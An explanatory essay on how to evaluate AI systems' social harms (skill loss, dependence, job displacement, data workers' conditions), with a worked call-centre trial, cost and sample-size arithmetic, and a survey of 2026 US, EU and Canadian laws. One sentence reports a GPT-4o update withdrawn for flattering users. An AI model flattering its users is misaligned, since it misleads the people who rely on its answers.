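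CIRCLE remains a proposal. Briggs, Westling and Skeadas have since developed test activities based on it (*Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*), but the classroom example has no results. Interviews, field trials and long-term monitoring are established methods, but nobody has yet shown that combining them in one sequence produces better evidence than running them separately. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge in *CIRCLE* that many teams may be unable to do the work alone.

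### Impact assessment and fixed criteria

Evaluators often decide what counts as failure before they start. For example, OpenAI's framework uses five criteria and ARIA uses guardrails. Fixed criteria make results comparable and stop a company from choosing whichever outcome makes it look best. But these tests find only the harms their designers thought of.

An impact assessment starts with the people a system could affect. In the most open form, evaluators consult those people before deciding which effects to study. *Testing LLMs in a sandbox isn’t responsible*, from Brown University's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign, argues for evaluations that researchers design with communities and local experts, and gives examples from voting information, journalism and legal analysis. The centre concedes that such methods may not scale or generalise.

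Canada has a compulsory impact assessment, though it is less open than this. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a federal department to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system that makes or supports administrative decisions about people, and to publish the result. The assessment is a scored questionnaire about matters such as how a decision affects people's rights, health and finances. The score puts the system in one of four impact levels, and at the two highest a human must make the final decision.

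The questionnaire also covers what the department has done to reduce the risks, including whom it has consulted. A department that scores at least 80 percent on these questions gets a 15 percent deduction from its risk score. That could move a system with a score of 55 percent from the third level to the second, where a human no longer has to make the final decision.

Canada gives departments credit for consulting people, but it writes the questions in advance. This has the advantage that every department has to answer them and anyone can read the answers, but a department can get credit for a meeting that changed nothing.

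An evaluator can get most of the benefit of both approaches by consulting people first and then settling the criteria before collecting any results. Participants should still be able to report unexpected harms. The evaluator would publish those reports separately, as leads for the next study, because a harm first noticed halfway through has no baseline to compare against.

### A six-month test in one call centre

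Suppose a hospital's call centre has 120 agents in 12 teams of ten. An AI assistant will listen to calls, suggest replies and fill in bookings. The hospital wants to decide by the end of July whether to give it to all the agents.

In December the evaluator consults new and experienced agents, their union, the senior agents who take over difficult calls, and patients, including some who speak little English. She meets them without managers in the room. She also talks to clinic receptionists, who tell her that patients come to their desk when a booking goes wrong. The hospital had planned to measure only call length and patient satisfaction, so she adds a count of the bookings that receptionists have to correct.

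She then pairs teams with similar experience and error rates, and tosses a coin to decide which team in each pair gets the assistant on February 1. The other six teams carry on as before. She assigns whole teams because agents who sit together would share the assistant's suggestions. The phone system sends each caller to the next free agent, so both groups should get similar patients.

| People affected | Outcome | When she measures it |
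|---|---|---|
| Agents | Errors on practice calls without the assistant; stress | January, April and July |
| Senior agents | Difficult calls passed to them per shift | Every week from January |
| Clinic receptionists | Bookings they have to correct | Every week from January |
| Patients | Wrong bookings in a random sample of calls; repeat calls within a week | Every month from January |
| Job applicants | Trainee posts advertised in the whole centre | January and July |

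The practice calls are a withdrawal test. The measure in the last row has no comparison group because all 12 teams share one hiring budget, so it can show that trainee posts disappeared but not why.

Before the test begins, the hospital agrees in writing what would stop the rollout. The rollout will stop if, at the end of April or July, the rate of wrong bookings is at least 2 percentage points higher in the teams with the assistant than in the teams without it. It will also stop if a nurse reviewing serious complaints confirms two cases in which the assistant led an agent to overlook urgent symptoms. The first confirmed case pauses the test. If the only harm found is that agents get worse at working unaided, the rollout can go ahead, provided that agents work regular shifts without the assistant.

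The 2-point limit depends on how much the sample can reveal. By the end of April, reviewers have checked 3,000 calls from each group, or 500 per team. Calls handled by one team resemble each other, because its agents share a supervisor and habits, so each extra call adds less information than a call from a new team would. If *n* is the number of calls in a group, *m* the number per team and ρ the correlation between calls within a team, then

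effective sample = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ).

With ρ = 0.005, the 3,000 calls give only about as much information as 860 independent ones. If 2 percent of bookings are wrong in one group and 4 percent in the other, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.6 points, so a 2-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Reviewing 6,000 calls from the same teams would reduce the margin only to 1.5 points, but spreading the original 3,000 over twice as many teams would reduce it to 1.3. Because there are so few teams, the real uncertainty is somewhat larger than these margins. The hospital therefore treats a gap between 1 and 2 points as a reason to extend the test rather than a pass.

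### Costs and failures

Even this modest test is expensive. Checking 12,000 calls over six months at ten minutes each takes 2,000 hours, or $80,000 at $40 an hour. Three two-hour sessions of practice calls for 120 agents cost $18,000 in wages at $25 an hour, and a half-time evaluator costs perhaps $50,000. The total, $148,000, is about 5 percent of what the agents earn in those six months. A small clinic would need much the same evaluator for far fewer staff, so the evaluator would cost a larger share of its payroll.

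Another AI system could check most of the calls, but people would still be needed. After a pilot in Singapore that tested generative AI applications, the AI Verify Foundation (2025) concluded that AI judges need careful design and human calibration, and that human experts are critical at every stage of testing.

Sites that volunteer for a test often expect it to go well. Suppose ten hospitals hear about the assistant and the three with the best training departments agree to test it. If wrong bookings fall by 1 point at those three but would rise by 1 point at the other seven, the published result would be a 1-point improvement, even though wrong bookings would rise by an average of 0.4 points across all ten. Random assignment within the three hospitals doesn't solve this. The evaluator should instead choose hospitals at random, pay them to take part, and publish how many refused and why.

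Results from one site may also not hold elsewhere. This call centre has a union and experienced senior agents, but a centre with high staff turnover might have nobody to catch the assistant's mistakes. Repeating the whole study everywhere would cost too much, but other sites could measure two or three of the same outcomes in the same way. If the results differ widely, a buyer should give more weight to sites like its own than to the average.

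The supplier may replace the model during the test. If the hospital accepts updates instead of freezing one version, the evaluator should record their dates. Suppose the gap in wrong bookings between teams with the assistant and comparison teams without it is 0.5 points in the eight weeks before an update and 2.5 points in the eight weeks after. Both groups worked through the same weeks, so a change in patients or clinic schedules probably doesn't explain the increase. The update is the most likely cause, although the agents using the assistant may also have become less careful over time.

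Consultation often fails because it comes too late. If a hospital has already signed a three-year contract for an AI system, its receptionists can influence little more than the training leaflet. The evaluator should keep a public list of every concern, with the change it led to or the reason for rejecting it. If no concern has changed the outcomes the test measures, its dates or the rule for stopping it, the people consulted would have good reason to doubt that taking part was worth their time.

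### Keeping up with new releases

Many developers would object that a six-month test is too slow, and the objection is strong if the test is meant to decide whether to release a particular model. A developer can't wait six months for every update. At Anthropic's recent pace, two more versions of a model could appear before the call centre test ended.

The hospital instead wants to know what happens when agents work with an assistant that suggests replies, an arrangement that usually lasts longer than any one model. An agent who lets the assistant look up clinic rules gets less practice, whichever version she uses. Her error rate with the assistant could change with the next update, so the hospital would need to keep measuring it. But some results, such as a serious rise in wrong bookings, might be visible as early as April.

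A staged rollout can provide much of the same evidence with less delay. Many organisations introduce software a few teams at a time anyway, often starting with the keenest. If the hospital chose the order at random, the teams still waiting would serve as a comparison group:

| Weeks | Teams with the assistant | Teams still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 3 | 9 |
| 7–12 | 6 | 6 |
| 13–18 | 9 | 3 |
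| 19–26 | 12 | 0 |

The evaluator compares teams using the system with teams still waiting for it in the same week, so a winter rush of calls affects both groups. She can estimate changes in errors, workload and stress over the first 18 weeks, and stop the next group of teams from starting if the results are bad. After week 18 she has no comparison group, and slower effects such as skill loss may only be starting then. Keeping the last three teams waiting until week 26 would extend the comparison to the full six months, but would delay access for a quarter of the staff by eight weeks.

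Developers could do the same on a larger scale by holding a lottery among their business customers for early access to a new feature. Researchers could then compare error rates, staff turnover and hiring at the firms that got the feature early and those that got it later. The comparison would end once every firm had the feature, so developers would have to ask a few firms to wait a year or more, and probably give them a discount.

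## Who should measure these harms, and what the results can change

A hospital that tests an AI assistant in its own call centre can learn things the developer could not have learned before release. One could conclude that developers are the wrong people to look for such harms at all, because loneliness, lost skill and unemployment depend on users, employers and institutions. If these harms are not properties of a model, testing the model won't find them, and adding them to a system card would only produce misleading numbers.

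### The case against testing models for social harms

The best-known version of this argument is *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). Its main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that lead people to a malicious web page. The email may be an ordinary request to click a link before a deadline, and the model writes it without being shown the page. To prevent the model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to prevent it from writing any emails.

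They make the same point about homework. A model can't tell whether a request to solve an equation comes from a student avoiding practice or an engineer in a hurry, though the same answer may harm the student and help the engineer. The argument applies even more strongly to job displacement, because the employer decides whether to lay people off when a model saves them time.

ShelterBench, a joke benchmark that takes testing for social effects to an extreme, ranks leading models by how much affordable housing each has created. All of them score zero. The joke is aimed at companies that promise social benefits but publish coding scores. It also illustrates the objection to such tests, because housing requires land, money and permits, so even a model that gave perfect advice on planning law would score zero.

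Testing in the wrong place could also do damage. If a developer published a displacement score of 7 out of 10, an employer could blame the model for layoffs the employer chose to make. A government might wait for a better model when it should be repairing its unemployment insurance.

### Why developers still have a part

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse. They say it applies less strongly to several other failures, and that it makes sense to study models to understand overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice. O'Keefe (2024) replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting, so people have to decide case by case.

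Housing and welfare show how to make that division. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tested how accurately models answer questions about SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. In June the best model got 71.7 percent right, and Vals AI has since retired the test because models have largely mastered it. The model and its tools determine whether an answer is correct, but a family's access to food also depends on a benefits office. In housing, a coalition letter published by the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) urged NIST to encourage benchmarks for areas such as housing, lending and employment, and to cover discrimination in its guidance. A tester can check whether a model treats two equally qualified tenants differently even during a housing shortage.

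The developer partly controls most of the four harms. For example, it designs the coding assistant, so it controls whether the assistant supplies a repair before the trainee has tried one. Whether she forgets how to trace faults also depends on her and her employer. The developer holds the logs that show how often she asks for a finished repair, and outsiders can't get them without help from the developer or the trainee.

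Developers bear some responsibility for the conditions of data workers, even though those conditions are not a property of the model, because they choose the contractor and agree the price. Narayanan and Kapoor refer to the "least cost avoider" principle, which places a duty on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. That will often be the developer for data work, but probably not for displacement, where the EU drafters' argument about downstream companies is stronger.

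### Dividing up the work

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that when a developer can't fix what a test reveals, "it is much better for them to not find out in the first place". They were referring to hacking, but a company that proved its assistant made programmers less capable would be in the same position. The organisation that holds the data therefore shouldn't be the only one measuring these harms.

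| Harm | Who holds the data | Who has a reason to look | Who could compel disclosure | What is missing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of data workers | Contractors hold pay and exposure records; developers hold the contracts | Unions, certifiers, customers with sourcing rules | Labour inspectors, courts, due-diligence regulators | A list of the contractors behind each model |
| Slow effects on users | Developers | Health agencies, parents, independent researchers | Legislatures, attorneys general, courts | Conversations linked over time to users' later wellbeing |
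| Skill loss | Employers and schools; developers hold chat records | Professional bodies, insurers, people who rely on the skill | Licensing bodies and safety regulators | Regular unaided tests with a comparison group |
| Job displacement | Employers, payroll firms, tax authorities | Statistical agencies, unions, finance ministries | Labour departments, legislatures | Workers' occupations in wage records, linked to firms' use of AI |

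Developers should publish the facts they already have, such as their contractors' names and how often a behaviour occurs in real conversations. They shouldn't have to forecast unemployment. Employers know which jobs they decided not to fill, but they have little reason to disclose this.

Statistical agencies can compare thousands of employers without naming any. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that at a US Senate hearing in July, Liya Palagashvili, a labour economist at the Mercatus Center, asked for employers' wage records to state each worker's occupation and for agencies to link business surveys to actual hiring and pay. Wage records that omit occupations show no change when a firm replaces five bookkeepers with five salespeople on the same wages. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bipartisan bill discussed at the hearing, would add questions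 about AI to federal surveys and track how workers move between affected jobs.

Government safety institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can examine models that are still secret. They could check a developer's proxy metrics using test cases the developer has never seen. They would be a poor substitute for labour inspectors or a statistical office, which have better access to workplaces and wage data.

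Independent researchers often have the fewest conflicts of interest but the worst access to models and usage data. They can send prompts to a model, but the version they reach may differ from the consumer product and may change during a study. A company that shares its logs can choose who studies them and which questions they ask. Some researchers ask users to donate their records, and 326 participants in the ChatGPT deactivation experiment did so, but people willing to share their chats may differ from those who aren't. The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but this covers a chatbot only if regulators designate it as one of those services.

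Privacy is a real obstacle to measuring these harms, though developers can also use it as an excuse not to. Following one person's conversations for a year can reveal an illness or an affair. Statistical agencies handle similarly sensitive tax and health records by keeping them on a secure system, where approved researchers run their analyses and take away only totals. Developers could do the same, with an outside body approving the projects.

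### What existing and proposed laws would reveal

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions for products such as customer-service bots. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year on those procedures and how many times they referred users to a crisis service.

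These reports will give outsiders a regular figure that they can't get now, but it counts referrals rather than people. If a service's referrals double, it may have twice as many users, users in worse distress, or a more sensitive detector. Adding the number of users and the detector's error rates would make the figure much more useful. The reporting duty also leaves out loneliness and dependence in people who never mention suicide. People injured by a violation can also sue, and their lawsuits may reveal internal documents.

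US lawmakers have been more active on layoffs, mostly by amending laws that require employers to give advance notice of large ones. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) covers the state laws and a bill in Congress. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) describes a broader measure that the state legislature had passed but the governor had not signed by late August.

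| Measure | Status | What it would reveal | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notices | In force since 2025 | Large layoffs that employers attribute to AI | Layoffs for which employers give another reason |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Whether large layoffs are connected to AI or other technology | Small cuts and reduced hiring |
| California SB 951 | Starts in July 2027 | AI's role in large layoffs, with quarterly state totals | Small cuts and reduced hiring |
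| New York AI Labor Information Act | Unsigned in late August 2026 | Yearly counts of displaced workers, hours cut or added, new jobs, and posts left unfilled | Most small firms, and posts that a growing firm never creates |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bill in Congress | AI-related layoffs at companies and federal agencies | Job losses that employers don't connect to AI |

New York's experience is discouraging because no layoff notice cited AI in the year after the state added a question about it. Employers across the country attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI between January and November 2026, according to announcements compiled by Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The two sources cover different places and periods, but a true count of zero in New York is hard to believe. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be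 a checkbox".

California's layoff notice law now has stricter wording, but SB 951 left its coverage thresholds and penalties unchanged, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), a summary by the law firm Littler. Those thresholds generally exempt layoffs of fewer than 50 people, so an employer could lay off 30 clerks without telling the state why.

Even an honest employer may not know what percentage of its layoffs to attribute to AI. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a federal proposal under which layoff notices would include an estimate of that percentage. Suppose a firm has 100 clerks, its orders fall by 40 percent, and AI halves the labour each order needs. It now needs 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 clerks, so 70 lose their jobs. If the firm counts the lost orders first, they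 account for 40 of the job losses and AI accounts for 30, or 43 percent. If it counts AI first, AI accounts for 50, or 71 percent. Both calculations are correct, so a law that requires a percentage has to specify the method.

That proposal may not become law. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that in July the proposal's backers introduced the part on overseeing frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which apparently omits the layoff notices.

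For data workers, the most relevant law is the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. It requires very large companies to look for human-rights abuses among their suppliers and act on them, and the rights it lists include a living wage and safe working conditions. It could also cover a developer based outside the EU that earns enough there. But legislators narrowed the directive after it passed, and companies don't have to comply until July 2029. The directive would reveal whether a developer has a process for checking its contractors, but an outsider might still not learn what a particular rater in Cavite earned or which model she worked on.

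### The SAFE AI Act draft

The most ambitious US proposal on frontier models is a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rivals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act. Those two bills rely on independent organisations to verify developers' work, whereas SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months.

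Evaluators inside a company could see far more than outsiders can, perhaps including the company's logs. What they looked for would depend on the standards the government set. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) emphasises public safety, critical infrastructure and national security. Jacobs is also a sponsor of the House version of the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which suggests she sees job losses as a matter for a separate law.

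The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a supplier's computers, the supplier could have a claim. The four harms mostly fall outside that wording:

- A data worker's injury comes from building the model, and the model took no action against her.
- A lonely or deskilled user is a customer, not a third party.
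- A displaced bookkeeper is a third party, but her employer intended the AI to do her work.

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes another draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but it can also discourage them from measuring it, because plaintiffs can use a study that finds harm as evidence. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring developers to study harms. They could also give some protection to companies that report problems promptly, as US aviation authorities do for pilots who report their own mistakes.

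### What a bad result can change

Manheim argues that information is, in a formal sense, worthless if it changes nobody's actions. The call centre test cost $148,000. If it had a 10 percent chance of stopping a rollout that would have done $2 million of damage, its expected value would be 0.1 × $2,000,000 = $200,000, so it would be worth running. But if the hospital has already signed a contract it can't leave, the test can't stop the rollout, and its value depends on whether other hospitals use the results. Before paying for a study, an evaluator should ask who could act on the results.

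**A release decision.** Refusing to release a model prevents less harm than it seems to if people can use another one. Suppose 2 million people want a new companion chatbot that would make 3 in every 1,000 users dependent. If a regulator blocks it, 90 percent of them will use a rival that makes 2.5 in every 1,000 dependent, and the rest will use nothing. Blocking prevents

2,000,000 × 0.003 − 1,800,000 × 0.0025 = 1,500 cases.

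If the developer instead stops the chatbot from urging people to stay, and this lowers the rate to 2 in every 1,000, that prevents

2,000,000 × (0.003 − 0.002) = 2,000 cases.

People also keep whatever benefit they get from the product. The power to block a release is still useful, because the threat of a block may persuade the developer to make the change. It works best for a specific behaviour that the developer can correct before launch, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update.

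A single pass-or-fail decision works poorly for skill loss because the same model can help a customer service agent learn and stop a student from learning. For job displacement, someone would have to decide how many lost jobs cheaper bookkeeping is worth, and legislators should make that decision because a safety team has no special authority to. Data workers have already been harmed by the time a model is ready for a release decision. But a regulator could require the developer to publish data workers' wages and name its contractors before release, since the developer can do so within days and would know about the requirement in advance.

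A law that let regulators block models might use thresholds like those in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates objected that this would make dangerous models harder to stop, and Anthropic promised revisions. Lowering the thresholds would do little to prevent slow harms, because a regulator would still need to show before release that the model threatened to cause them.

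A limit on the whole industry would keep people from getting around it by switching to a rival. The SAFE draft would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models gain capabilities. Slower progress could give displaced workers more time to find other jobs, but it would also delay the benefits. The draft's sponsors are concerned with dangers other than job loss.

The results can change a product's default settings. A school could ask for a chatbot that gives hints before answers, and an employer could switch off the coding assistant for one morning a week. Defaults can differ between students and professionals, and the buyer can reverse them if they fail. Students who want answers may move to a rival product, so the change is more likely to last when the school or employer buys the product.

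**A contract with suppliers.** A developer that learns of bad conditions can drop the contractor, but that may leave the workers with no job. It would usually do better to pay for improvements and give the contractor a deadline for making them. In the earlier example, Liza needed a quoted rate of $4.65 an hour instead of $4 to earn a living wage. At 22 paid hours a week, the increase costs $14.30 a week, or about $744,000 a year for 1,000 raters, which is little for a large developer. The contract should also cover subcontractors and let an outside assessor speak to workers, or the money may never reach them.

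Governments can use public spending to respond to job displacement without proving which model caused it. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a Senate bill under which benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with 26 weeks at most under the current standard. Nobody would have to show that AI took a particular job, whereas a tax on automation would require some estimate of the harm.

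Such a trigger misses concentrated losses. If an occupation employs 2 percent of the labour force and a quarter of its members lose their jobs, national unemployment rises by only half a percentage point. Obernolte's draft proposed studying special help for workers displaced by AI, modelled on existing help for people who lose jobs to foreign trade. Such help could reach workers in a small occupation, but officials would have to decide who qualified, and they would face the problem of the 43 and 71 percent again.

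### When a score becomes a label

Companies may also use a result to sell their products. ImpactBench's "AI Nutrition Label" already gives models letter grades, and a developer could keep displaying a good grade on its website long after replacing the model that received it.

A company can make a model look better than it is by choosing which results to publish. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions of a companion chatbot, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the highest score will be about 4.6 points above the versions' true score. If the company publishes only that result, it can advertise an improvement that happened by chance. A test that developers can't see in advance is harder to game but, as Manheim points out, also less transparent to the public. One compromise is to keep questions secret while they are in use and publish them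 once they are replaced.

Food labels also suggest what a chatbot label should contain. A food label lists the amount of sugar, not its effect on the buyer's weight, which also depends on what else she eats. A chatbot label could similarly list the version, the date, and how often the chatbot urged users to stay, for example in 12 of 100 test conversations. A grade such as "B for wellbeing" would overstate what such a test can measure.
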